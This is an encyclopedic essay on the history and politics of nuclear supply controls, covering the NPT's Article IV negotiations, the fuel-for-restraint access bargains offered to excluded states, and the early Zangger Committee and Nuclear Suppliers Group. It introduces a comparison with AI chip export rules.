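# Access to nuclear technology in return for supply controls, and the comparison with AI chip export rules

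## Why nuclear supply was restricted and what excluded states could be offered

Nuclear supply controls are export restrictions meant to keep buyers of nuclear fuel and equipment from using them to make weapons. Since the 1950s, supplier countries have paired these restrictions with offers to the countries subject to them: help with research and medicine, reactors, fuel, and a right to peaceful use under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Governments have argued ever since about whether the offers were worth having and whether they made the restrictions easier to accept. The argument extended to artificial intelligence (AI) in January 2025, when the United States issued a rule that set different levels of access to AI chips for different groups of countries.

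The nuclear dispute arose because some plants that make fuel for power stations can also make the explosive material for bombs.

### The fuel cycle

Mills concentrate mined uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Most reactors need a higher share of uranium-235. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists the next stages as conversion of the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and then enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Ordinary reactor fuel is enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

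Enrichment plants today use centrifuges, whose rotors spin the gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them and passes the gas from one to the next.

A fabrication plant then makes the enriched uranium into pellets and fuel rods, and the rods go into a reactor. In the reactor, the uranium-235 splits and gives off heat, while some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The used fuel goes into storage or, in a few countries, to a reprocessing plant, where operators chop up the rods, dissolve the contents in hot nitric acid and extract the uranium and plutonium with an organic solvent.

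Two of these stages, enrichment and reprocessing, can yield bomb material. Centrifuges that produce uranium enriched to 5% can also enrich it to 93%, the level weapon designers are said to prefer. The United States developed reprocessing for its wartime bomb project, and eight other countries have since separated plutonium for weapons, according to *Plutonium Separation in Nuclear Power Programs* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2015). The amounts involved are small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) warns against reading these figures as the minimum for a bomb; the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium.

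A power reactor poses a much smaller weapons risk without an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Its fresh fuel is too dilute for a weapon, and its plutonium stays in intensely radioactive used fuel until somebody reprocesses it.

American officials distinguished dangerous nuclear activities from safe ones before any export trade existed. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a US government study of March 1946, held that developing atomic energy for peace and developing it for bombs are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". The report concluded unanimously that a ban on weapons policed by inspection alone offered no prospect of security, because nations would still own the dangerous plants and suspect one another of misusing them. It proposed that an international agency run the dangerous activities, which included uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production, and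 that nations and companies be free to pursue the rest: medical and scientific tracers, small research reactors, and power reactors running on material treated ("denatured") to make it unfit for bombs. The two groups could not be fully separated, since the report estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one elsewhere. Within two weeks of publication, a Department of State press release carried a caveat from Manhattan Project scientists that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety.

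The international agency proposed in the 1946 plan was never created. The plan's split between safe and dangerous activities survived, but a few governments and their companies came to control the dangerous plants. A country without enrichment plants therefore depends today on a foreign supplier rather than on an international body to which it would have belonged.

### Why suppliers offer fuel and withhold the plants

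The case for selling fuel but not enrichment plants rests on a piece of arithmetic. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant takes F kilograms of feed and produces P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 concentrations of x_f, x_p and x_w. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* sets out the standard formula:

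SWU = W·V(x_w) + P·V(x_p) − F·V(x_f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln[(1 − x)/x]

The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer of May 2026, applies it to natural uranium at 0.7%, with waste at 0.3%. Making one kilogram of reactor-grade uranium at 5% takes 7.29 SWU. Making one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium at 93% takes about 202 SWU, which looks like a far larger undertaking. But suppose the operator starts from reactor-grade material. One kilogram at 93% then requires 19.7 kilograms of the 5% uranium and a further 58 SWU. The work already embodied in that feed is 19.7 × 7.29, or 143.6 SWU, so the share of the total done before the weapons effort begins is

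143.6 ÷ (143.6 + 58.0) = 71%.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early, because the early stages handle nearly all the material. Producing one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium, and the plant has removed about 212 kilograms of that by the time the concentration reaches 5%. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that about 90% of the effort is complete at 20%, the upper limit of what counts as low-enriched uranium.

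A large power reactor needs about 20,000 kilograms of uranium fuel enriched to 5% each year, which takes 146,000 SWU of enrichment work. On Holdren's figures, the same centrifuges could instead produce enough weapons-grade uranium each year for about 15 bombs of the simple gun type, at 50 kilograms each, or 29 of the more efficient implosion type, at 25 kilograms each. A plant far too small to fuel a power reactor can still produce enough uranium for weapons. Holdren puts Iran's enrichment capacity before the US strikes of June 2025 at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, too little to fuel the country's single power reactor at Bushehr. Even 60,000 SWU would in theory have been enough for about six gun-type bombs a year.

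Most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb has therefore already been done when reactor fuel is shipped, but the recipient lacks the equipment to do the remaining 29%. This is why a supplier can deliver fuel under inspection for decades with moderate risk, yet refuse to sell a single cascade of centrifuges. The supplier can reduce the risk further by taking back the used fuel, which contains plutonium, as Russia does at Bushehr.

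Suppliers also argue that buying enrichment makes more economic sense than building a plant, and the figures support this for small nuclear programmes. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry reference page, gives a spot price of $92 per SWU for March 2022. At that price, enrichment for a large reactor costs about $13 million a year. A plant that the French company Areva planned for Idaho would have cost $2 billion and served more than twenty such reactors. A country with one or two reactors would struggle to recover that kind of investment, particularly as the world has had surplus enrichment capacity for years.

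The enrichment market is also very concentrated. Four companies held almost all of the world's capacity in 2022: Russia's Rosatom, with 44%, the British-Dutch-German group Urenco, and one company each from France and China. A buyer who can get fuel cheaply now may still worry about getting it next year. Holdren lists a hedge against Russia cutting off the fuel for Bushehr among the plausible motives for Iran's enrichment programme, alongside the option of a weapon. Some governments also value enrichment for the national standing it brings. When Argentina's president Cristina Kirchner announced the reopening of an old enrichment plant, she described it as the return of a right that the country should never have renounced. The plant stopped again in 2018 without having served any commercial need, which supports the suppliers' economic argument but does not show that Argentina's government had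 misjudged its own aims.

### What an access bargain is

In an access bargain, suppliers restrict a technology and offer the restricted countries some assured use of it in return for commitments. They usually offer the product rather than the means of making it. For example, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran were part-owners of Eurodif, a French enrichment plant that began work in the 1970s. Ownership entitled them to a share of the enriched uranium but gave them no access to the technology.

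Aid is not given in exchange for a commitment. When the IAEA helps a poor country set up radiotherapy for cancer, the patients benefit whether or not anyone has promised to forgo enrichment. Aid can become part of a bargain, though. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, notes that donors have given extra money to IAEA projects in NPT member states precisely as a benefit of membership. A plain sale lacks the assurance of future supply and most of the buyer's commitment. Once the buyer has paid and the seller has delivered, neither has any obligation to the other about next year's fuel or what the buyer may build at home.

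Coercion is harder to distinguish from self-interest. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguishes them by how they affect the actor. By his test, coercion leaves its target worse off than before, even if giving in is prudent. A self-interested choice leaves the actor better off than any other available option would, even if someone else has coercively narrowed the options.

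That last qualification applies to much of nuclear trade. Suppliers first refuse to sell enrichment plants, then offer fuel to countries that promise not to build them. A country that accepts is better off than it was just before the offer, but it may be worse off than it was before the restriction. Supplier governments tend to make the first comparison and excluded governments the second, so they can agree on every fact about an offer and still disagree about whether it was generous. Which comparison is right depends on whether the restriction was justified in the first place, a question of legitimacy that no definition settles.

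### Acceptance and legitimacy

A state accepts a restriction when it joins it, complies with it or stops contesting it, for whatever reason. The restriction has legitimacy for that state when the state regards it as rightful rather than merely unavoidable. Hurd defines legitimacy as the belief that a rule ought to be obeyed, and stresses that compliance alone cannot show it, because a state may comply out of fear, self-interest or conviction.

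For decades, South Korea accepted a US ban on enrichment and reprocessing without regarding it as legitimate, and built no plants for either. Nina Tannenwald reports in her 2013 essay *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that South Korean leaders found the arrangement deeply unfair because Washington allowed Japan and Europe, which were also US allies, to have both technologies.

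Governments less often believe in a rule without accepting it, since they have little reason to resist a rule they think is right. International inspection comes close to being an example, because non-aligned states believed in it but declined more of it on unequal terms. Tannenwald counts the need for inspections among the principles on which NPT members broadly agree. Yet the nuclear powers failed to persuade the non-aligned states at a review conference to support stronger inspections, which would have placed most of the additional burden on countries without nuclear weapons.

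Hurd expects actors who accept an arrangement out of self-interest to keep recalculating and to leave when something better appears. On this view, a country that forgoes enrichment only because nobody will sell it a plant would change course once it found a seller or its own engineers succeeded, while a country that thinks the restriction is right would not, or at least not so quickly. How a country acts when it has such an opportunity is better evidence of its motives than its official statements, because governments have reasons to present themselves as good citizens or as hard bargainers.

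Some critics of arms control doubt that fairness matters. They think states decide about nuclear weapons on grounds of security and use talk of unfairness as a pretext. Tannenwald replies that states not seeking weapons regularly make the same complaints. This is a good answer to the charge of pretext, but a less complete one to the claim that fairness does not alter behaviour, because a state can sincerely resent a rule and still obey it, as South Korea did. Tannenwald accepts rules that treat states differently as long as the difference has a principled basis and like cases are treated alike.

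### Five questions for any offer

Offers of access have ranged from a phrase in a treaty to a warehouse of fuel. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What does the supplier promise, and does the promise bind? Under Article IV of the NPT the parties undertake to "facilitate" nuclear exchange, but the United States made clear during the negotiations that this would not compel anyone to supply anything. A delivery contract is narrower and more useful to a utility that has to refuel next spring.

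2. What does the recipient give up? It may only have to admit inspectors to an imported reactor. It may have to open its whole nuclear programme to them, or renounce enrichment and reprocessing for good, as the United Arab Emirates did in an agreement with the United States. A renunciation costs little to a country with no plans to enrich and a great deal to one with half-trained engineers and a site.

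3. Are the conditions known in advance, and are they equal for all? A country can plan around a published criterion that it is able to meet. It cannot plan around a supplier's case-by-case judgment, and if a neighbour gets better terms for no stated reason, it will draw its own conclusions about the principle involved.

4. Who can interrupt supply? One government with a licensing office can stop a shipment over a quarrel that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Several competing suppliers, or a fuel bank (a physical reserve held for countries whose normal supply has failed), make that threat weaker, provided that the same government does not also control the reserve.

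5. Do the recipients help to make the rules? Export guidelines have mostly come from groups of exporters. Harald Müller, in the Hiroshima Report (2013), treats the exclusion of developing countries from these "exporter clubs" as a grievance in its own right, distinct from the quarrels over how much cooperation they should receive, how heavily it should weigh against non-proliferation, and whether need or market terms should govern it. Hurd's account suggests why more fuel would not remove it: a state's belief that a rule is rightful can come from the way the rule was made as well as from its content.

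## From Atoms for Peace to Article IV, 1953 to 1970

Before it offered other countries access to nuclear technology, the United States tried secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred American officials from sharing information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with any foreign government, even those of Britain and Canada, which had taken part in the wartime bomb project. The policy did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in August 1949, or Britain in October 1952. By 1953 the British were building a power station at Calder Hall, while American companies could not lawfully sell a reactor abroad.

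In his "Atoms for Peace" address to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower said that the nuclear knowledge held by several nations would eventually reach others, possibly all others. He proposed that governments with nuclear stockpiles give part of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity for regions short of power. Each contribution would slightly reduce a military stockpile. Eisenhower also saw it as an advantage that the plan could start without a worldwide inspection system, which the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on since 1946.

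The offer was narrower than the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. National governments would keep the dangerous plants, and Eisenhower's agency would hold only some of their output. Soviet diplomats objected in 1954 that an agency that spread power reactors would also spread plutonium for bombs. The United States answered that inspectors would check whatever the agency supplied.

Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to allow exports under bilateral "agreements for cooperation", in which the recipient guaranteed peaceful use. Turkey signed the first in June 1955. That month Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of research reactors for friendly countries, and officials capped each contribution at $350,000. Bilateral supply thus began two years before the international agency existed.

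### An agency meant to hold nuclear material

Governments adopted the Statute of the IAEA in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957. The drafters expected members to make nuclear material available and the agency to keep some of it in its own depots. A government that wanted reactor fuel would submit a project to the agency. The Board of Governors would check whether the plan was technically sound, whether the country had the staff and money for it, and whether the country could get the material elsewhere. The Board would also give weight to the needs of underdeveloped areas. If it approved the project, the agency would arrange the supply, and the government would promise not to use the project for military purposes and to admit inspectors.

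The Statute also let a government keep as much of the plutonium from such a reactor as it needed for research or for reactors it had specified, under continuing inspection. The agency could require the government to deposit any surplus, to prevent national stockpiling, but had to return the material when the government needed it for a permitted use.

India opposed these provisions in the Statute talks. The physicist Homi Bhabha, who led its nuclear programme, complained that inspectors would visit only countries that needed the agency's help, while countries with their own uranium and plants, including all three nuclear powers of the day, would escape inspection. He also argued that the controls would not work as intended, since a technically able country could apply what it learned from an inspected project in a separate, uninspected programme. India also objected to the agency's control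 over plutonium, because it planned to use plutonium to start a generation of reactors that would run on its large thorium deposits. It won a compromise that let countries keep the plutonium they needed. The inequality Bhabha described remained, because the Statute tied safeguards to aid.

The agency then handled very little material. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. In 1959 the agency arranged its first supply, three tonnes of Canadian natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor.

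*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker 1980), a history by an Egyptian delegate to the treaty talks, lists several reasons for buyers and sellers to deal directly rather than through the agency. Supply contracts ran for long periods, and a government could sign one well before it needed the fuel. The agency had trouble acting as a go-between when a customer wanted enrichment done in another country. Developing countries had financed power stations only through bilateral deals. Direct supply could come on easier terms. In 1956, for example, Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use, with no inspections to check it. A bilateral agreement also left the supplier free to choose its customers and to stop deliveries.

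Developing countries had some voice in the agency. Its Statute reserved seats on the Board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, first worldwide and then by region. In the early years Brazil, India and South Africa held regional seats, as did Australia and Japan. But the agency distributed little, and the important contracts were made outside it.

### Drafting Article IV

The Non-Proliferation Treaty set stricter conditions for access. Under the Statute, a country accepted inspection of the aid it received. The treaty would require every party without nuclear weapons to renounce them and to open all its peaceful nuclear work to inspectors, whether or not it had received aid. In November 1965, the General Assembly had asked for an "acceptable balance" of obligations between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Access to civilian technology was one of the few things the nuclear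 powers could offer in return.

The talks took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, with the American and Soviet delegates as co-chairmen. Timerbaev (1999), who took part on the Soviet side, recalls in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that neither government's first draft, in 1965, had an article on peaceful uses. In August 1966, eight non-aligned members asked for an explicit statement that help to developing countries would increase. In April 1967, Henry Owen, head of policy planning at the State Department, wrote that non-nuclear states feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status" and suggested assurances about civilian technology. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018), a collection of declassified papers published for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, includes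 his memorandum. US negotiators wanted to hold a peaceful-uses article in reserve as a later concession, but their Soviet counterparts persuaded them to include it at once.

The joint draft of 24 August 1967 covered peaceful nuclear energy in a single paragraph. It preserved an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and added rights to take part in the exchange of information and to contribute to further development, but it imposed no obligations on anyone. Industrial countries cared about these rights as much as poor ones did. In April, West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, had told the Bundestag that the country's future as a modern industrial state depended on unhindered civilian nuclear work.

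Mexico tried to back the right with a duty on other countries to help. Its amendment, quoted in a telegram to the U.S. Department of State of 18 September 1967, gave parties in a position to do so "the duty to contribute", according to their ability, to the production, industries and other applications of nuclear energy, especially in countries without nuclear weapons. The next day Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, presented this as a fair exchange, arguing that countries that gave up experiments they might otherwise have carried out should receive the scientific and technological benefits of those experiments. But he conceded, in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967), that the obligation would be "imperfect and general" and that its practical significance would depend on the will of the nuclear powers.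 The phrase about ability limited the duty further, because it covered legal ability as well as money and skill, and private owners held patents on much of the knowledge.

The suppliers refused even this. Canada's delegate feared an unrestricted obligation to meet every request, and Britain's delegate worried that some countries would expect "to receive for nothing what other countries have worked hard to produce". On 2 October the American and Soviet negotiators, Adrian Fisher and Alexei Roshchin, agreed that the word "duty" was unacceptable, although Roshchin thought it very desirable to satisfy Mexico in some other way. Over lunch on 24 October, Fisher showed Castañeda a substitute text. Castañeda asked for wording under which the parties "shall contribute". Fisher stressed the importance of the word "cooperate", and Castañeda did not object. Shaker notes that an obligation to cooperate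 in contributing is less firm than an obligation to contribute.

| Text | Exchange of technology | Help to other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Joint draft, 24 August 1967 | Right to participate; information only | Right to contribute |
| Mexican amendment, 19 September 1967 | Right to participate; scientific and technological information | "Duty to contribute", according to ability |
| Joint draft, 18 January 1968 | Right to participate; scientific and technological information | Those able to do so "shall co-operate in contributing" |
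| Final text, 31 May 1968 | Right to participate and undertaking to facilitate; equipment, materials and information | The same, with regard for the needs of developing areas |

Nigeria supplied the words "undertake to facilitate". Its delegate argued that participation calls for "a dialogue and not a monologue", and could not see how anyone would exercise the right to participate without a guarantee that the other side would too. American delegates saw no need for the change when Nigeria proposed it in Geneva, but accepted it that spring at the General Assembly. The final text includes both the undertaking and the right. The US representative there called the sharing of technology "a commitment to action by nuclear Powers" and by others able to contribute.

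Italy wanted an assured supply of fuel. It had reached the limit of its hydroelectric power, and most of its reactors were American designs that ran on enriched uranium, which came mostly from the United States. Shaker adds that Italians remembered how hard it had been to get German coal during the Second World War. In August 1967 the foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers periodically transfer fissionable material from military to peaceful use and sell it to non-nuclear states at a reduced price. Delegates praised the plan but never seriously examined it.

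In February 1968 Italy tried again, with an amendment on the supply of nuclear material and equipment. Officials in Washington objected internally that it would permit transfers without safeguards, according to a declassified US State Department history of the negotiations. In public, however, the chief US negotiator, William Foster, said that the undertaking to co-operate already covered the supply of nuclear material, so Italy had achieved its essential purpose and the treaty needed no further language.

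At the General Assembly, the co-chairmen finally added "equipment" and "materials" to the article. The Assembly's resolution commending the treaty went further, declaring in its preamble that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear material and equipment for processing, using and producing it. This was close to what Italy had wanted, but the resolution was not binding.

Other proposals were less successful. A Spanish memorandum of February 1968 asked for the article to cover the whole technology of reactors and fuels, but the co-chairmen did not adopt this. Mexico's reference to "production" and "industries" was also dropped from the clause on assistance, which kept only "applications". Switzerland and Nigeria wanted a binding commitment to share "spin-off", the civilian by-products of weapons research, but got only a line in the preamble. They may not have lost much. Sweden's delegation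 reported that its reactor programme had not suffered from the lack of such knowledge, and the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, called the industrial spin-off "infinitesimal".

During the Senate's hearings on the treaty, the US Atomic Energy Commission said it did not read Article IV as compelling the United States to start costly programmes or meet all requests, or as overriding the Atomic Energy Act. The commission would go on deciding case by case how to co-operate with each country. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told senators that parties would have to co-operate only so far as they were in a position to, and that reciprocity might be a factor. But Timerbaev quotes Seaborg as saying that the "ransom" for the non-nuclear countries' signatures had got rather out of control.

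Several governments without nuclear weapons shared the commission's assessment of Article IV and objected to the article. India's delegate found no binding commitment in it, and South Africa's delegate thought it hardly adequate. Belgium's delegate warned that without real co-operation, the military division between nuclear and non-nuclear states would spread to civilian life and call the treaty itself into question.

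On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly nonetheless commended the treaty, with 95 votes in favour. American negotiators believed that concessions like those to Mexico had helped. In September 1967 they had told Washington that many non-aligned governments would judge from the response to Mexico's amendments whether the co-chairmen meant to force a fixed text on them. This is evidence of what American diplomats thought, but Burr points out that evidence from foreign archives would be needed to show how the amendments affected other governments.

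The main holdouts gave other reasons. Papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that Indira Gandhi kept open the option of a bomb because of China and Pakistan, and that Australia's prime minister was unwilling to give up that option for 25 years. García Robles told the Mexican government that the Argentine and Brazilian delegates recognised the treaty's value but would not support it while it banned peaceful nuclear explosions (*Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles*, 1968). A firmer promise of reactors and fuel would probably not have moved India or Australia.

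The treaty's most exact promise of supply was for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and other large projects. Under Article V, countries without nuclear weapons can obtain the benefits of these explosions without discrimination, through an international body if they wish, at a price that excludes the cost of research. Article IV specifies neither a price nor a body to deliver what it promises. Yet no government ever formally requested an explosion under Article V, which Timerbaev attributes to the danger of contamination and the lack of a convincing practical need.

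### The non-nuclear states ask for more

Countries without nuclear weapons had meanwhile planned a conference of their own for March 1968. The American and Soviet governments did not want it to meet before the General Assembly had dealt with the treaty, so in December 1967 they agreed to support it if its sponsors postponed it to August. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July, before the delegates met in Geneva. Four nuclear powers sent observers, who took no part in the debates, and China ignored its invitation.

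The conference asked for much that Article IV lacked. One resolution, sponsored by Japan and six European states, urged the nuclear powers to make fissionable material available for civilian programmes under safeguards. Another, initiated by Latin American states, asked the IAEA to consider setting up a "Fund of Special Fissionable Materials", meaning enriched uranium and plutonium. Shaker traces the idea to Fanfani's plan from the year before. Five Soviet-bloc states opposed this second resolution and seventeen countries abstained, among them Canada, Japan, the Scandinavian countries and most of Western Europe. Shaker suspects that the advanced countries without weapons had realised they would eventually have to share the cost. The proposal therefore divided the states without nuclear weapons according to how much technology they had. The IAEA did not set up the fund, and did not own a reserve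 of reactor fuel until 2019.

Switzerland's draft resolution called for effective access to advanced nuclear technology, "including that hitherto kept secret", and named uranium enrichment. Spain's delegate argued that withholding such knowledge was contrary to the spirit of Article IV. The Swiss then settled for a milder text, which invited the nuclear powers to tell the IAEA periodically what they might be able to declassify.

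Few developing countries had an immediate use for enrichment secrets. Most did not yet have a research reactor, and they needed training, technical help and capital. The delegate of the United Arab Republic (Egypt) warned that poor countries could become a nuclear version of the old semi-colonial market, selling raw material to advanced states and buying back finished products. At the conference's request, the UN secretary-general appointed experts to report on what nuclear technology could do for development. In its resolution, the General Assembly singled out one of their many recommendations, which was that international lenders, especially the World Bank, should review their attitude to financing large nuclear installations. Article IV contains nothing on finance, and a country that could not borrow the money for a reactor gained little from a right to exchange equipment.

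Some of the proposed conditions on aid came from developing countries. Pakistan wanted suppliers to deny nuclear assistance to any country unless it had signed the treaty or had otherwise renounced nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards. The target was apparently India, whose delegate replied that developing countries would be restricting their own access to technology for the first time. Delegates cut the draft down to an appeal for scientific institutions to admit foreign students and researchers.

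### What the clauses commit anyone to

Paragraph 1 of Article IV begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Lawyers call this a saving clause. It stops anyone from using the treaty's prohibitions to deny a right that states already have. Castañeda described it as simply a legal interpretation of the treaty as a whole. The right covers "research, production and use" and belongs to all parties "without discrimination". Romania wanted to add "on a basis of equality", but Canada's delegate thought the wording already meant this.

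States must also exercise this right "in conformity with Articles I and II". Under Article I, nuclear powers promise not to help other states make nuclear explosives, and under Article II those states promise not to make or acquire them. The condition therefore limits the purpose of a nuclear programme but does not list forbidden equipment.

Paragraph 2 of Article IV lacks this reference to Articles I and II. Some developing countries concluded that non-proliferation could not limit the duty to exchange technology, and suppliers answered that this view was contrary to the spirit and meaning of the treaty. The suppliers had the stronger argument, since a government that exports equipment under Article IV is still bound by Article I.

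In the first sentence of paragraph 2, every party undertakes to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The sentence does not define what is possible, so each supplier decides for itself. Under the second sentence, parties "in a position to do so" are to co-operate in contributing to peaceful applications, "especially" in treaty members without nuclear weapons. The drafters did not specify which parties were in that position. The nuclear powers certainly were, and a country such as India or Brazil might give help to some countries and receive it from others. After a request from Chile, the drafters made a late addition that these parties are to consider the needs of developing areas.

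The word "especially" does not exclude countries outside the treaty. When a senator asked whether the treaty distinguished between signatories and other countries in nuclear co-operation, William Rogers, the US secretary of state, said he did not think so. The Soviet delegate in Geneva had promised members only "a greater degree of confidence" in future co-operation.

Article III.2 bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce enriched uranium or plutonium, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material concerned. Timerbaev calls this the first basis in international law for controlling nuclear exports. The rule covers sales to buyers outside the treaty, but it does not require those buyers to accept inspection of anything else. Access was therefore a weak reward for joining from the start, because India,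 Pakistan and Israel could import under safeguards on the item alone, while a treaty member had to accept safeguards on its entire peaceful programme to obtain the same goods.

Industrial countries, including West Germany, Japan, Italy and Switzerland, insisted on Article III.3 because they feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants or steal commercial secrets. Article III.3 requires safeguards to respect Article IV and to avoid hampering development or trade, including trade in equipment for the "processing, use or production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes". It limits inspectors but does not reduce exporters' freedom to refuse a sale.

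### Three readings of the right

Governments and analysts read this text in three ways. Some hold that every party has a right to the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. Others, especially supplier governments, hold that the article protects peaceful use but entitles nobody to supplies. The American analysts Henry Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni argue that the right excludes making nuclear fuel. International lawyers start with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words and turn to the negotiating record when the words leave doubt, so each reading has to fit both.

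The treaty's text supports a right to the whole fuel cycle, if that means a right to build the plants at home. Paragraph 1 of Article IV limits this right only through Articles I and II, which ban nuclear explosives. Article III.2 permits exports of equipment for producing enriched uranium and plutonium as long as safeguards apply. That permission would be odd if no country without nuclear weapons could lawfully own such equipment.

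American officials took the same view while the treaty was under negotiation. In November 1967 a US team told Japanese officials in Tokyo that the treaty would not ban research and development on enrichment. Burr writes that the US publicly accepted even reprocessing, provided it was under safeguards. Iran has since relied on this reading of Article IV to justify its enrichment programme.

But the same American team told the Japanese that the United States would not disclose information on its own enrichment plants, because of their direct link with weapons. A country may build such a plant, but no clause entitles it to someone else's design. Article IV also does not protect a plant intended for bombs, since that would violate Article II, though other governments will usually find the intention hard to prove.

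Supplier governments can cite the record to support their view that nobody has a claim on them. They struck out the duty Mexico proposed, rejected Italy's amendment and told the Senate that American discretion would survive. Taken literally, however, their view conflicts with the verbs in paragraph 2. Parties "undertake to facilitate" and "shall also co-operate", and the American representative called the first a commitment to action when presenting it. Foster had also assured Italy that the undertaking covered nuclear material.

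A supplier that refused all civilian nuclear trade with a member in good standing, over a quarrel unrelated to weapons, would have trouble reconciling the refusal with its undertaking. It could much more easily justify selling reactors and fuel but withholding enrichment plants. Members are entitled to some good-faith co-operation, but the supplier decides how much, and the treaty provides no tribunal to hear a buyer's complaint. The promise therefore gave the Italians little security against an interruption in deliveries, which had been their original worry.

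The case for excluding fuel-making from Article IV rests on the treaty's text, drafting history and purpose. Paragraph 1 covers the production of "nuclear energy", which need not mean the production of fuel, and the article mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. Spain asked for fuel technology to be included, but the co-chairmen did not take up the request. The treaty also requires safeguards to prevent diversion to weapons, and if inspectors cannot give timely warning of diversion at an enrichment or reprocessing plant, the plant's peaceful status is open to doubt.

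But this is the least convincing of the three as an account of what governments agreed in 1968. The rejected amendments dealt with supply and assistance, so their rejection shows that suppliers would not bind themselves to provide fuel technology, not that the other parties gave up the right to develop their own. The purpose argument may justify a new restriction, but it has to overcome Article III.2 and the assurance to Japan. National Security Archive papers show that, as the treaty approached its vote at the United Nations, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then withdraw and quickly acquire a bomb. The analyst did not suggest that the treaty already forbade the preparatory steps. The proposed remedy was for the United States to maintain a global presence, so that vulnerable countries would feel less pressure to make nuclear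 decisions.

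## Supplier controls, interrupted fuel contracts and failed talks, 1974 to 1987

On 18 May 1974 India, which had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from the research reactor that Canada had agreed to provide in 1956. The reactor used heavy water, which slows neutrons while absorbing very few, so it could run on natural, unenriched uranium. Indian engineers separated the plutonium from the irradiated fuel in India's own reprocessing plant. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor, and the State Department later concluded that some of it had most likely helped to make the plutonium.

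The United States, like Canada, had relied without inspections on India's promise of peaceful use. Indian officials said they had kept the promise because they regarded the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The claim was not absurd in 1974, since Article V of the NPT offered its members the benefits of such explosions. But at U.S. Senate (1980) hearings on fuel exports to India, Senator John Glenn recalled that the United States had given India a note four years before the test ruling out the use of US materials in any nuclear explosive.

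### The suppliers' lists

The first group of nuclear exporters had begun work before India's 1974 test. Article III.2 of the NPT requires safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using nuclear material, but does not define the phrase. From 1971, fifteen states that sold such equipment, or expected to, met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition and on common procedures, so that a strict exporter would not lose business to a lax one. Official papers in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) show that the Zangger Committee reached consensus in 1972. The IAEA circulated the resulting list on 3 September 1974, less than four months after the test. The test therefore did not prompt governments to write the list, though it may have hurried them into declaring their support for it.

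The committee called its document a "trigger list", because the sale of any item on it triggers a demand for safeguards. According to NTI's *Zangger Committee*, a buyer outside the treaty must promise not to use the item for explosives, accept IAEA safeguards, and impose the same terms on anyone to whom it re-exports the item. The promise covered "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, which closed the gap that India had used. The list had no force in international law. Each member announced separately that it would follow the list, and every April the members told one another in confidence what they had sold to countries outside the treaty.

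France had not joined the NPT and did not take part. To include France, the main exporters started a second set of talks in London in 1975. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany attended the first meetings of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The group's own account, *Why was the NSG created?*, describes them as major suppliers "in and outside of the NPT". Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland had also joined by 1977.

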